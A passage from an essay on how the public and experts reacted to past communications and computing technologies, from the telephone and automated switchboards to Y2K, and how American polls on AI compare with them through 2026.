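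Such a document invites people to list dangers. Anderson also searched for fifteen concerns and only five hopes, so the totals of 338 and 52 do not show that people worried more than they hoped. He admits the draft may have suggested some of the words, but thinks this balances out because people also complained about what it left out. That is possible, but he did not test it. The comments also predate ChatGPT, so most of the people who wrote them had not yet used a chatbot.

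His own account of the telegraph gives limited support to his practical conclusion. Hopes of economic benefit came true, but hopes of world peace and a spiritual utopia did not. Two fears had definite results. Complaints about monopoly led to nationalisation in Britain, and concern about illegal messages led to controls in a European treaty.

### Did experts dismiss the telephone?

Western Union probably turned down an offer to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents in 1876 or 1877, reportedly for $100,000, though much of the evidence for the offer comes from what Bell's assistant, Thomas Watson, recalled decades later. According to a popular story, the company refused because its experts thought the invention was worthless.

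The famous quotations are less reliable. Many books and websites quote an internal Western Union memo of 1876 saying that the telephone has "too many shortcomings" to be taken seriously, but nobody has produced the original. Phil Lapsley, who writes on telephone history, tried to trace it and concluded in 2011 that it was bogus. Western Union's president, William Orton, supposedly asked what use his company could make of an electrical toy. That remark appears in histories written long after his death.

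Orton had reasons to refuse even if he thought the telephone was useful. Bell's early instruments worked badly over long distances, and long-distance messages were Western Union's main business. Bell's chief backer, Gardiner Hubbard, had also spent years lobbying Congress to set up a rival to Western Union. And the company changed its mind within about a year. It hired Thomas Edison to improve the telephone and entered the telephone business before the end of 1877. When it settled a patent suit with Bell's company two years later, it had about 56,000 telephones in service. It gave them up in return for a fifth of Bell's rental income for 17 years.

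In 1879 a parliamentary committee on electric lighting asked William Preece of the British Post Office whether the public would take up the telephone widely. He said he thought not. He suspected that reports of its use in America were exaggerated, and said that Americans needed it more because Britain had a superabundance of messengers and errand boys. The shorter version, in which the Americans need the telephone but "we have plenty of messenger boys", is a later paraphrase, often given with the wrong date.

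Preece knew the technology, having demonstrated Bell's telephone to British scientists in 1877. His forecast was also more accurate than its reputation suggests. By 1914 the United States had roughly ten telephones for every hundred people, and Britain had fewer than two. Cheap messengers may have been part of the reason, but so was Preece's employer, the Post Office. In 1880 a court ruled that a telephone was legally a telegraph, which put telephones under the Post Office's monopoly, and the Post Office had telegraph revenue to protect.

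Both men underestimated the telephone. They compared it with what their organisations already had, and both organisations stood to lose from it. Whitehouse, by contrast, had been too confident about the first cable, so communications experts did not always err in the same direction.

### How Americans used the telephone, and why farmers gave it up

Americans don't seem to have been afraid of the telephone either. Heisel found no panic in thirty years of headlines. In *America Calling* (1992), a history of the telephone in the United States up to 1940, the sociologist Claude Fischer found mostly mild complaints. People objected to gossip, neighbours listening in on shared lines and callers interrupting dinner. In 1926 the Knights of Columbus, a Catholic men's organisation, suggested its members discuss whether the telephone made men lazy and whether it was breaking up home life and the old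 practice of visiting friends.

Fischer looked for such effects in national records and in the Californian towns of Palo Alto, San Rafael and Antioch. He found no sign that the telephone had transformed social life. People mostly used it to do more of what they already did, such as keeping up with friends and relatives nearby. On this evidence, the fear that visiting would die out was mistaken, and so was the hope that the telephone would create communities regardless of distance.

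For decades, the telephone companies also misjudged what their customers wanted from the telephone. Many of their managers had come from the telegraph business, and they sold the telephone as a tool for business, ordering groceries or calling a doctor. Some discouraged idle chat because it tied up the lines. Customers, especially women, chatted anyway, but the companies didn't begin to advertise sociable calls in earnest until the 1920s.

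The share of American households with a telephone rose from about 35 per cent in 1920 to 42 per cent in 1929, but the Depression brought it down to 31 per cent by 1933. Farmers had been keen early adopters. The Bell companies showed little interest in thinly populated areas, so farmers set up cooperatives and strung their own lines, sometimes along fences. But the share of farms with a telephone fell from 39 per cent in 1920 to 34 per cent in 1930 and 25 per cent in 1940, and did not return to its 1920 level until about 1950.

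Fischer gives several reasons. Crop prices collapsed after 1920, and many families could no longer afford the subscription. The cooperatives' cheap lines were wearing out and service was getting worse. Farmers also had other ways to end their isolation. The share of farms with a car rose from 31 per cent in 1920 to 58 per cent in 1930, and farmers could get weather forecasts and market prices by radio.

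Here, hundreds of thousands of families used a new technology for years and then gave it up, without any panic or campaign against it. They had apparently decided that it was no longer worth the money. People who argue from precedent usually assume that adoption is permanent, but in this case it was not.

### The operators

Until the 1930s most American callers had to ask an operator to join the two lines by plugging a cord into a switchboard. This became harder as the network grew, because an exchange with N subscribers has N × (N − 1) ÷ 2 possible pairs, or about 50 million for 10,000 subscribers.

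In 1920 the telephone company AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and about half its workers were operators. Almost all the operators were young, white, American-born women. They accounted for about 4 per cent of all such women with jobs. Up to 40 per cent of operators left each year, so perhaps one in seven women born around 1900 worked as an operator at some point. Mechanical switching let callers make their own connections. Turning the dial sent electrical pulses to equipment at the exchange, which selected the right line.

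Caprettini and Voth contrast this change with the mechanization of threshing, which was less gradual. Across the country as a whole, the change to dial service was gradual, and the last Bell exchange did not convert until 1978. But in a small or medium-sized city, the company typically switched every subscriber within a few minutes. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these sudden changes to study what happened to the women.

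They used AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to find when cities switched to dial service. Their main analysis covers 2,845 cities that had no more than 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had switched by 1940. They compared changes in employment in the cities that switched with changes in cities of similar size that still had operators. The timing was partly a matter of chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939. Before the switch, employment rates had followed similar trends in both groups of cities.

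Feigenbaum and Gross followed individual operators by finding the same women in the next census, ten years later. Many had married and changed their names, so the researchers used family trees that genealogists had put online. This gave them about 27,500 operators. They compared each one, where possible, with working women of similar age and background in her neighbourhood. Then they checked whether the difference between operators and their neighbours was larger in cities that had changed to dial.

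Operators in those cities were 8 percentage points less likely than operators elsewhere to still be operators ten years later, a drop of about a third. They were also about 4 points less likely to be working at all. Women who were over 25 at the start fared worst, and were about 7 points less likely to have a job. Those still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation. A few found other jobs in the telephone industry, and older operators were more likely to move away. The average losses would have been larger if so many women had not left work during the decade anyway, usually to marry.

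In a government survey that the Women's Bureau published in 1933, 18 of 78 women who had lost their jobs to dial telephones in two cities were back with the telephone company a year later. Another 33 had found work elsewhere, for example as shop assistants, clerks and waitresses, and the remaining 27, about a third, had done neither. Many of those who found work had spent time unemployed and now earned less.

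The next generation did better. The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 per cent as soon as a city changed over, but the share of young women with jobs stayed about the same. More of them became secretaries and typists, whose pay was similar, or worked in restaurants, where it was lower. The youngest were the most likely to work in restaurants. Feigenbaum and Gross write in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, a brief for the Cato Institute, that people at the time wrongly feared that opportunities for young women had gone for good.

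That conclusion is plausible but not certain. The lost operator jobs amounted to 0.66 per cent of all young white American-born women in these cities. The estimated effect on the share with any job was +0.03 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.43, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to +0.9. That range includes a fall of 0.66 points, so it is just possible that none of the lost jobs were replaced. This is less likely because secretarial and restaurant work both grew far more than they would have if the young women had spread out across existing occupations.

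Feigenbaum and Gross think new jobs appeared because employers found new uses for workers who had become available. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, and new job titles such as "medical stenographer" appeared in this period. Cheaper telephone service was not the reason, because companies usually raised their rates after installing dials. The young women did not push other groups out of secretarial or restaurant work. Their wages show no clear fall, although the data cannot rule out a change of up to 10 per cent either way.

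AT&T's engineers had predicted the direct effect well. In 1917 they expected dial equipment to remove the need for up to 80 per cent of operators in large cities. People who feared for the operators were also right, since many lost jobs they would otherwise have kept and did not find equally good ones. Fears for the next generation of young women were mistaken on average, but in the cities where the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after the telephone company installed dials.

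## Computers and automation: reactions from the 1950s to the 1990s

In 1965, Louis Harris & Associates asked Americans whether they felt threatened by automation at work. Only 8 per cent said yes, and more than three in four said automation would make no difference, according to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*.

The 8 per cent is not comparable with the seven in ten Americans who told Quinnipiac University (2026) that AI would reduce job opportunities. Harris asked about people's own work, and someone can feel safe while expecting machines to put many others out of a job. Marist Poll also gives neither the exact question nor the number of people who answered it. Unemployment fell from 5.2 per cent in 1964 to 4.5 per cent in 1965, which probably also made people less worried, because a machine is less threatening when other employers are hiring.

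### Useful tools and thinking machines

In 1963, Robert Lee, a researcher at IBM, surveyed about 3,000 American adults on their attitudes to computers. He published the results in 1970. Interviewers read out statements about "electronic brain machines" and asked people whether they agreed. *A study of attitudes about computers among faculty of three community colleges* (Agnir, 1989) reprints 17 of the statements. They include praise, such as that the machines are very important to the space programme, and worries, such as "Someday in the future, these machines may be running our lives for us."

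Lee used factor analysis, which finds statements that people tend to accept or reject together, and identified two groups of statements. One group described the computer as a beneficial tool that speeds up science and business. The other described it as an "awesome thinking machine" that can think as people do and makes the individual count for less. The two attitudes were largely independent, so Lee could infer little about whether someone was frightened of computers from whether they thought computers useful. Asking only whether people were for or against computers would not have distinguished the two attitudes.

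The method shows which opinions people tended to hold together, but not how many people held them. The phrase "electronic brain" may also have encouraged people to imagine a machine that thinks. In a Canadian survey, 35 per cent of respondents thought computers could make some important decisions better than people, but only 14 per cent thought computers could think the way humans can (Government of Canada, 1972).

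Computer enthusiasts also ran surveys. Ahl (1976), in *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society*, reported the answers of 843 people in the United States and Germany to a questionnaire from the magazine *Creative Computing*. About 85 per cent agreed that computers would improve education, and only 5 per cent disagreed. Fewer, 64 per cent, approved of computers that stored credit ratings, compared with 75 per cent in a 1971 survey co-sponsored by *Time* magazine. About a third of Ahl's respondents had training or experience in computing, a far higher share than in the general public in 1975, so his results probably overstate how favourable the public was.

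Morrison's *A survey of attitudes toward computers* (1983) found gloomier attitudes in Australia than Lee had found in the United States, with much concern that computers would take jobs, dehumanise people and control their lives. Morrison suggested that attitudes might have changed since Lee's study, but comparing two countries cannot show a change over time, because Australians and Americans may have differed all along. Morrison also suggested that such worries could become a barrier to the spread of computers around the world, but they did not.

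Surveys measure a trend better when they repeat the same question. In eight surveys between 1983 and 2003, the US National Science Foundation asked people whether they agreed that "computers and factory automation will create more jobs than they will eliminate". GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, points out in *Trend across time* that the statement gives no date, so one person may have been thinking of next year and another of the next century. When GovAI later asked about "automation and AI" instead, about as many people disagreed as in the earlier surveys. Fewer agreed and more said they didn't know, but part of that change may be because GovAI ran its survey online, while the earlier ones were by telephone.

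### Home computers and the early internet

The most detailed poll from the 1990s is the Times Mirror Center's *Technology in the American Household* (1994). By then 31 per cent of American households had a personal computer, and 55 per cent of people with jobs used a computer at work. Interviewers asked 3,667 adults how they felt about "computers and technology" and offered three answers. Sixty-five per cent liked them, 5 per cent disliked them and 25 per cent had mixed feelings. The centre's overview counted mixed feelings as dislike and reported the result as 65 to 30.

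People who used a computer at home were much more positive:

| Use of a home computer | Like computers and technology | Think they give people more control over their lives | Worry "a lot" or "some" about privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 57% | 37% | 57% |
| Rarely or occasionally | 82% | 47% | 51% |
| Most days | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| Everyone | 65% | 42% | 55% |

Someone who disliked computers was less likely to buy one, so the table can't show that using a computer changed people's minds. Agnir has some direct evidence that it sometimes did. In December 1984 he surveyed 159 teachers at three small colleges in Massachusetts, most of whom already had a favourable view of computers, and later interviewed a few of them again. Buying a computer had changed the minds of some of the humanities teachers. Others mentioned a helpful trainer or a feeling that computers were inevitable. One writing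 teacher dated his "computer phobia" to about 1980, and said it eased after he had to use a computer to typeset the college newspaper and found it friendlier than he had expected.

People who liked computers could also distrust what others did with them. Almost half of the people who used a computer most days worried about their privacy. Lee's survey similarly found that people could approve of computers and still be uneasy about them.

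At most 6 per cent of Americans went online in 1994. The Times Mirror Center's *Technology in the American Household* (1995) found that the number had more than doubled within a year, but that few users considered anything they did online essential. Email was the only feature they used regularly, and they had not yet begun to shop online. The survey covered 3,603 adults and had a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so the finding was sound. By March 2002, 69 per cent of Americans used the internet, according to Gallup's *Computers and the Internet*. The 1995 survey was a poor guide to this later use because it recorded the views of people who hardly knew what the internet was for.

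The public's good opinion of the computer industry has not lasted either. Gallup found that 67 per cent of Americans viewed the industry positively in 2001 and 75 per cent in 2017, but only 48 per cent in August 2026. These are opinions of companies, and people can come to dislike a company while still using its products. Still, the drop after 2017 does not fit a simple story in which alarm gives way to acceptance.

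### The alarm of 1964

Politicians, intellectuals and union leaders worried far more about automation than Harris's respondents did. In February 1962 President Kennedy said the decade's major domestic challenge was to keep people employed as automation replaced workers. Even earlier, Time had reported a forecast that intelligent machines would replace about 7.5 million American workers within ten years, including 78.4 per cent of the men in larger factories. The forecast proved badly wrong, and American factories employed more people in 1970 than in 1950.

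On 22 March 1964 a group calling itself the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Johnson a memorandum. Its signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the writer Michael Harrington. The three revolutions were in weapons, in human rights and in "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. Their argument about cybernation went roughly as follows:

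1. Cybernated factories can produce almost without limit and need fewer and fewer workers.
2. Most people can buy goods only because they earn wages, so when they lose their jobs they also lose their share of what the machines produce.
3. Ordinary economic growth will not create enough new jobs to solve this problem.
4. The government should therefore give everyone an adequate income as a right, whether or not they work.

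The signatories knew that earlier machines had not caused permanent mass unemployment, but they thought cybernation was fundamentally different. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* describes a common view at the time that the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which still depended on workers, had been only a first stage, and that computers had begun a stage of full automation.

Some evidence supported fears about automation. Unemployment had averaged more than 5 per cent in every year since 1958, even as output grew. Some skilled workers could also see that machines might replace them. Newspaper printers in New York struck for 114 days from December 1962, partly over equipment that set type automatically from punched tape. In 1974 their union accepted computerised typesetting in return for lifetime jobs for the printers already employed. Their trade did disappear, as the croppers' had, but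 the printers had a strong union and got much better terms.

Congress set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress later in 1964, and its report of February 1966 was the closest thing to an official reply. The commission's members included Walter Reuther of the car workers' union, Thomas Watson of IBM and the economist Robert Solow. They tested the claim of a break with the past by looking at productivity, reasoning that if machines were replacing workers at an unprecedented rate, output per hour of work should be rising at an unprecedented rate too. It had risen by about 2 per cent a year in the decades before the end of the Second World War and by about 3.2 per cent a year since. But much of the acceleration came from farming, and without farms the later figure was about 2.5 per cent. The commissioners concluded that productivity growth had increased, but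 not enough to amount to a revolution.

They blamed unemployment on slow growth in spending. Their reasoning rests on a simple relationship:

growth in jobs ≈ growth in output − growth in output per worker

If output per worker rises by 3 per cent a year and the labour force grows by 1.5 per cent, the economy has to grow by about 4.5 per cent to keep unemployment from rising. From the late 1950s it had often grown more slowly than that. After a large tax cut in 1964 and higher spending on the Vietnam War, output grew by around 6 per cent a year, and unemployment was down to 3.8 per cent in 1966. Computers kept spreading throughout the boom, so the fall in unemployment would be hard to explain if they had been its main cause.

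The commissioners summed up their view as "technology eliminates jobs, not work", but they also recommended a minimum family income and half a million public-service jobs for people who could not find other work. These proposals were close to those in the 1964 memorandum, although the commissioners rejected most of its analysis of the problem.

The signatories overreacted, judging by the evidence available at the time. They treated six years of moderately high unemployment as a sign of permanent change, when the productivity figures already pointed to a more ordinary cause. Those figures are still a useful test, because a technology that replaced most workers would make output per worker grow much faster than the economy could find new work for people.

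### Forecasts that computers would soon do everything

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, was far more confident about the technology than the signatories. In 1965 he wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1957 he had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, a forecast he published with Allen Newell in 1958. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after that deadline.

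Yet Simon did not expect mass unemployment. He thought more capable machines would raise wages, and that people would keep working wherever their advantage over machines was greatest. In 1966 he called automation a bogeyman that distracted people from real problems such as poverty and the nuclear bomb. Someone can therefore overestimate a technology and still be right that alarm about it is premature, because predicting how capable machines will become is different from predicting how they will affect employment.

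Simon had reason to be optimistic, because a program he had written with Newell and Clifford Shaw in the mid-1950s could prove theorems in logic, which seemed a high intellectual achievement. They extrapolated from problems that people find hard to tasks that people find easy, such as recognising a face or walking across a cluttered room, which proved much harder for machines than logic.

Other experts were more cautious. In Time's *The Cybernated Generation*, published the same year as Simon's forecast, a Honeywell scientist put the computer at about the level of an amoeba compared with the brain. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Norbert Wiener said there was definitely a danger of machines getting the upper hand if people did not take a realistic attitude. A survey in *The computer and you* (Spinrad, 1965) found that some scientists who used computers feared that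 their own thinking might suffer, and with it the aesthetic appeal of science. The heaviest users were nevertheless the most convinced that they would use computers more.

Sceptics made mistakes too. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked chess programs for playing poorly, and two years later he lost to one.

AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. About a third expected machines to match human intelligence in 20 years, a third in 50 years, and a third later still. They also disagreed about whether the risk of a takeover by machines was negligible or substantial. Nobody knows how the respondents were chosen, but if they were at all typical, a large minority of experts shared Simon's twenty-year forecast and there was no consensus.

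Forecasts about computers in the home were also premature. Agnir recalls the futurist Herman Kahn predicting that by 1980 computers in some homes would run the heating and the cooker, keep the accounts and look after the baby.

### Why productivity took so long to rise

By the 1980s economists were asking why computers had done so little to raise productivity. Solow, the former commissioner, wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour had grown by nearly 3 per cent a year from the late 1940s to 1973, but grew by only about 1.5 per cent a year over the next two decades, while companies spent heavily on computers.

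The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, yet by 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not supply half of it until about 1920, and the largest productivity gains came in the following decade.

David traced the delay to the way factories worked. A steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran down from the shaft to every machine. Factories were often several storeys high so that the machines could stand close to the engine. At first, owners who bought an electric motor put it where the engine had been and kept the shafts and belts, which saved a little money. Once each machine had its own small motor, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest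 and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. But this meant redesigning the factory, and few owners would demolish a sound building to do it. David estimated that the spread of these small motors accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

On this account, a company that put computers on its clerks' desks and kept its old procedures was like the owner who kept his shafts and belts. The comparison has weaknesses. Computers fell in price far faster than electricity had, so companies had less reason to wait. And there may have been less of a puzzle than Solow's remark suggests, because computers were still a small part of the economy. Economists estimate the direct effect of a type of equipment as

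contribution to growth ≈ share of national income it earns × growth in the amount in use

If computers earn 1 per cent of national income and their number grows by 20 per cent a year, they add only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated a contribution of about this size in 1994.

Productivity growth then roughly doubled between 1995 and 2004. Oliner and Sichel attributed about two-thirds of the acceleration in the late 1990s to making and using information technology. Robert Gordon, another American economist, thought much of the improvement was confined to the industries that made computers and other durable goods. The faster growth lasted about ten years, which is short for a technology often compared with electricity.

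People who dismissed computers as overrated in 1987 gave up too soon. This history is now a standard argument for expecting AI's effects to arrive only as fast as its use spreads. But a delay doesn't show that a payoff is coming, because a technology that will never raise productivity looks the same as one whose users haven't yet reorganised their work. The delay also helps to explain why the fears of 1964 did not come true when people expected. If machines barely raise output per worker across the economy, they can't be replacing workers on a large scale, though they may still be ruining a particular trade.

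### The year 2000 bug

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s often stored only the last two digits of a year, because computer memory was expensive. To find the age of someone born in 1965, a program in 1999 would calculate 99 − 65 = 34. In 2000 it would calculate 0 − 65 = −65. Depending on the program, the result might be a nonsensical date on a letter, a wrong payment or a system that stopped working, and engineers often could not tell which without inspecting and testing the program.

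Governments and companies spent years preparing their computers for the year 2000. Estimates of the worldwide cost ranged from about $300 billion to $600 billion. The US Department of Commerce put the American share at about $100 billion, including more than $8 billion for the federal government. These figures are rough, and some of the money went on new equipment that organisations would soon have bought anyway.

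Very little broke down. An American spy-satellite system could not process images for several days, and radiation-monitoring equipment failed at a Japanese nuclear plant without endangering anyone. In Britain, some card terminals had stopped accepting payments a few days before the new year. The most serious failure, at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, came to light only in May. The laboratory's computer had been miscalculating the ages of pregnant women and had given 154 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Four women it had classed as low-risk had babies with the syndrome, and two others had abortions after the error was discovered.

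Many people concluded that Y2K had been a false alarm. Their reaction illustrates the preparedness paradox, in which good preparation prevents most of the harm and the lack of harm then makes the preparation look unnecessary. The quiet New Year's Day was poor evidence either way, because it was likely whether programmers had fixed a dangerous bug or the bug had never been dangerous.

Better evidence comes from places that prepared little. Italy and Russia started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, and neither suffered a disaster. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that their experience, and that of small businesses that had hardly prepared, showed that much of the spending had been wasted. He thought many organisations could have repaired their vital systems and waited to see which others failed.

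The comparison is not clear-cut, because countries that spent less on Y2K repairs often depended less on old, custom-built software and so had less to repair. They also benefited from work done elsewhere, since a software company that corrected its product for American customers could send the same correction to customers in Italy. Small businesses mostly ran standard programs on fairly new machines. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who worked on the repairs, maintains that the danger was real and that the effort prevented thousands of failures. Engineers had found faults in important systems when they set the clocks forward in tests, and that evidence does not depend on what happened on 1 January 2000.

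Both sides may be partly right, because organisations had to choose how much to spend as well as whether to act. A bank had good reason to repair its software if tests showed that it would miscalculate every loan, but a company that replaced every office computer without testing any of them probably overreacted. National totals and the lack of widespread failures on 1 January 2000 aren't enough to show how much of the money was wasted. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar organisations, with similar software, that had prepared to different degrees.

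## How the public has reacted to AI

The argument from precedent implies four predictions about AI that polls and figures on use can test:

1. Worry fades as people use the technology.
2. The young accept it first.
3. People adopt it despite their complaints.
4. Opposition stays with those whose trade it threatens, as it did with the croppers.

By late 2026 the American evidence supported the third prediction and went against the second and fourth. On the first it was mixed.

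### What Americans say

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. In November 2021, 37 per cent were more concerned and 18 per cent more excited. By June 2026, the figures were 52 and 9 per cent. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, notes that the 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples. That may have made AI sound less threatening, so part of the rise in concern could come from the change in wording.

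Most of the change came in one jump rather than gradually. In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Pew still found only 38 per cent of Americans more concerned than excited about AI. By the summer of 2023, the share was 52 per cent. It has hardly moved since, and was 50 per cent when Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026. But the share expecting more good fell by only 4 points, from 38 to 34 per cent, while the share with no opinion fell by 7, so much of the rise may have come from people making up their minds. The September edition, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that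 53 per cent expected more harm than good, little changed even though warnings about rogue AI agents had been in the news.

The results depend heavily on whether the pollster offers a middle answer. Pew and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania survey, both offer one. Quinnipiac does not, nor does the poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos, reported in ABC's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

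| Poll (2026) | What it asked about | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | AI's effect on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Harm or good in daily life | 53% | not offered | 34% |
| ABC News, October | Good or bad for society | 57% | not offered | 42% |

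Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row, but quoting only the 9 per cent figure gives a very different impression of the public from quoting only the 42 per cent figure.

All four polls used probability samples, meaning the pollster chose telephone numbers or home addresses at random. Many other polls on AI use opt-in panels, which anyone can join online. Roser leaves those out, citing an opt-in poll in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to a random sample, 3 per cent agreed. Opt-in polls on AI carry a further risk, because people who fill in surveys online probably spend more time with computers than most. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on an online panel, also found views getting worse between April and August 2025. Its results are more useful for showing the direction of opinion than for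 measuring it.

Differences in wording also explain some apparent contradictions between the autumn 2026 polls. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 73 per cent of respondents said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. In the October ABC poll, only 33 per cent said the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction. Both figures may be right, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent could be very concerned and still not call the risk high.

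In Quinnipiac's poll, 30 per cent of respondents wanted American companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which used a panel run by the polling company YouGov, found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. The two questions differ, because a pause until a safety check is milder than a permanent stop. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reported on an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In that poll, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow.

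### Other countries are less worried

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, 34 per cent of people in the median country were more concerned than excited about AI. The figure was about half in the United States and Italy, and 16 per cent in South Korea. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of respondents in China thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. The real gap may be smaller, because Ipsos used online panels and its Chinese respondents were more urban and better educated than the country's population.

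South Koreans and Americans can use many of the same chatbots, so the technology alone can't explain why their opinions differ so much. Because of this difference, the four predictions may hold in South Korea even if they fail in the United States.

### Does using AI reduce worry?

People who use AI a lot think better of it. In its summer survey the Annenberg Public Policy Center compared people who had not used AI in the past month with light users and with heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day:

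| | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's effect on the US to be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Expect it to be positive | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Expect a negative effect on jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Expect a negative effect on privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

The first two rows fit the prediction, but the last three do not. Heavy users were as worried about jobs and privacy as people who never used the technology. Robert Lee found a similar split in attitudes to computers in 1963.

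Even the first two rows can't show that using AI changes minds, because people who dislike AI are less likely to use it. The same problem arose with home computers in 1994. Other polls have found smaller or opposite differences. In Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, which randomly sampled 1,221 adults in April 2026, 46 per cent of weekly users feared AI would harm politics, compared with 55 per cent of people who never used it. The Greek news site Gazzetta reported the survey under the headline *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* ("AI entered the ten greatest fears for the first time"). This doesn't necessarily mean that fear rose, because 2026 was also the first year in which Chapman asked specifically about AI.

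Knowledge about AI appears to strengthen both concern and excitement. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 50 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything. They were also more likely to be very excited about it (12 per cent compared with 3 per cent). However, people rated their own knowledge, and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a gap between what Americans know about AI and what they think they know.

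On balance, public worry about AI has neither clearly risen nor clearly fallen since 2023 as use has spread, which suggests that using AI does not calm people much. Between Quinnipiac's polls of April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 per cent, and the share who expected harm also rose. But Rutgers found that confidence in AI to act in the public interest was 46 per cent in August 2026, almost the same as in late 2024, and Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) found a modest rise in positive feeling over the previous year.

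A better test would follow people who start using AI and see whether their opinions change. Annenberg could run this test, because it interviewed the same 1,241 people in February–March and June–July 2026. Across the whole group, the share expecting AI to harm the country fell by only 1.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3). But Annenberg's published tables don't separate new users from the rest.

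### The young use it more and like it less

In Annenberg's summer survey, 37 per cent of adults under 30 were heavy users of AI, compared with 21 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Yet 47 per cent of the younger group expected AI to affect the country negatively, compared with 30 per cent of the older group. Annenberg interviewed only 213 people under 30, so the margin of error for that group is about 9 points, but the gap was wider in the winter.

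Other polls of random samples also found that younger people were more negative about AI than older people. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those 40 and over. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 81 per cent of adults born from 1997 onwards said AI would reduce job opportunities, compared with 57 per cent of those born before 1946.

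The difference between age groups depends on the question. Quinnipiac also asked how concerned people were about AI in general, and 35 per cent of Generation Z were very concerned, compared with 39 per cent of baby boomers. In the CBS poll, views were not closely related to age. Still, none of these American polls showed that young people were clearly more accepting of AI than older people.

Young adults' fear of losing a job they already have probably isn't the main reason. In Annenberg's winter survey, 29 per cent of adults under 30 worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 44 per cent of those aged 30 to 49. Young adults may be thinking about careers they have not yet started. They are also much more likely than people 65 and over to expect AI to harm the environment (67 per cent compared with 35 per cent).

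People who say that the young accept new technology may be thinking of those who grew up with it, but the youngest adults in these polls were about 14 when ChatGPT came out. Today's small children could still come to find AI ordinary, which polls of adults can't yet show. The pattern in these polls may also be partly specific to the United States, since in several countries in Pew's 2025 survey younger adults were more likely than older ones to be mainly excited about AI.

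### Faster than television?

Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of American adults had used AI tools in the month before its survey, which ran from late December 2025 to early January 2026. Verasight, a polling company, calls this the steepest adoption curve on record for any major consumer technology. The table sets its figure beside the nearest equivalents for four earlier technologies:

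| Technology | What the figure counts | Share | Start of the count | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | Households with a set | about 65% in 1955 | Post-war sales, 1946 | 9 |
| Personal computer | Households with one | 62% in 2003 | IBM's PC, 1981 | 22 |
| Mobile phone | Adults with one | 62% in 2002 | First American network, 1983 | 19 |
| Internet | Adults who use it | about 68% in 2005 | First popular web browser, 1993 | 12 |
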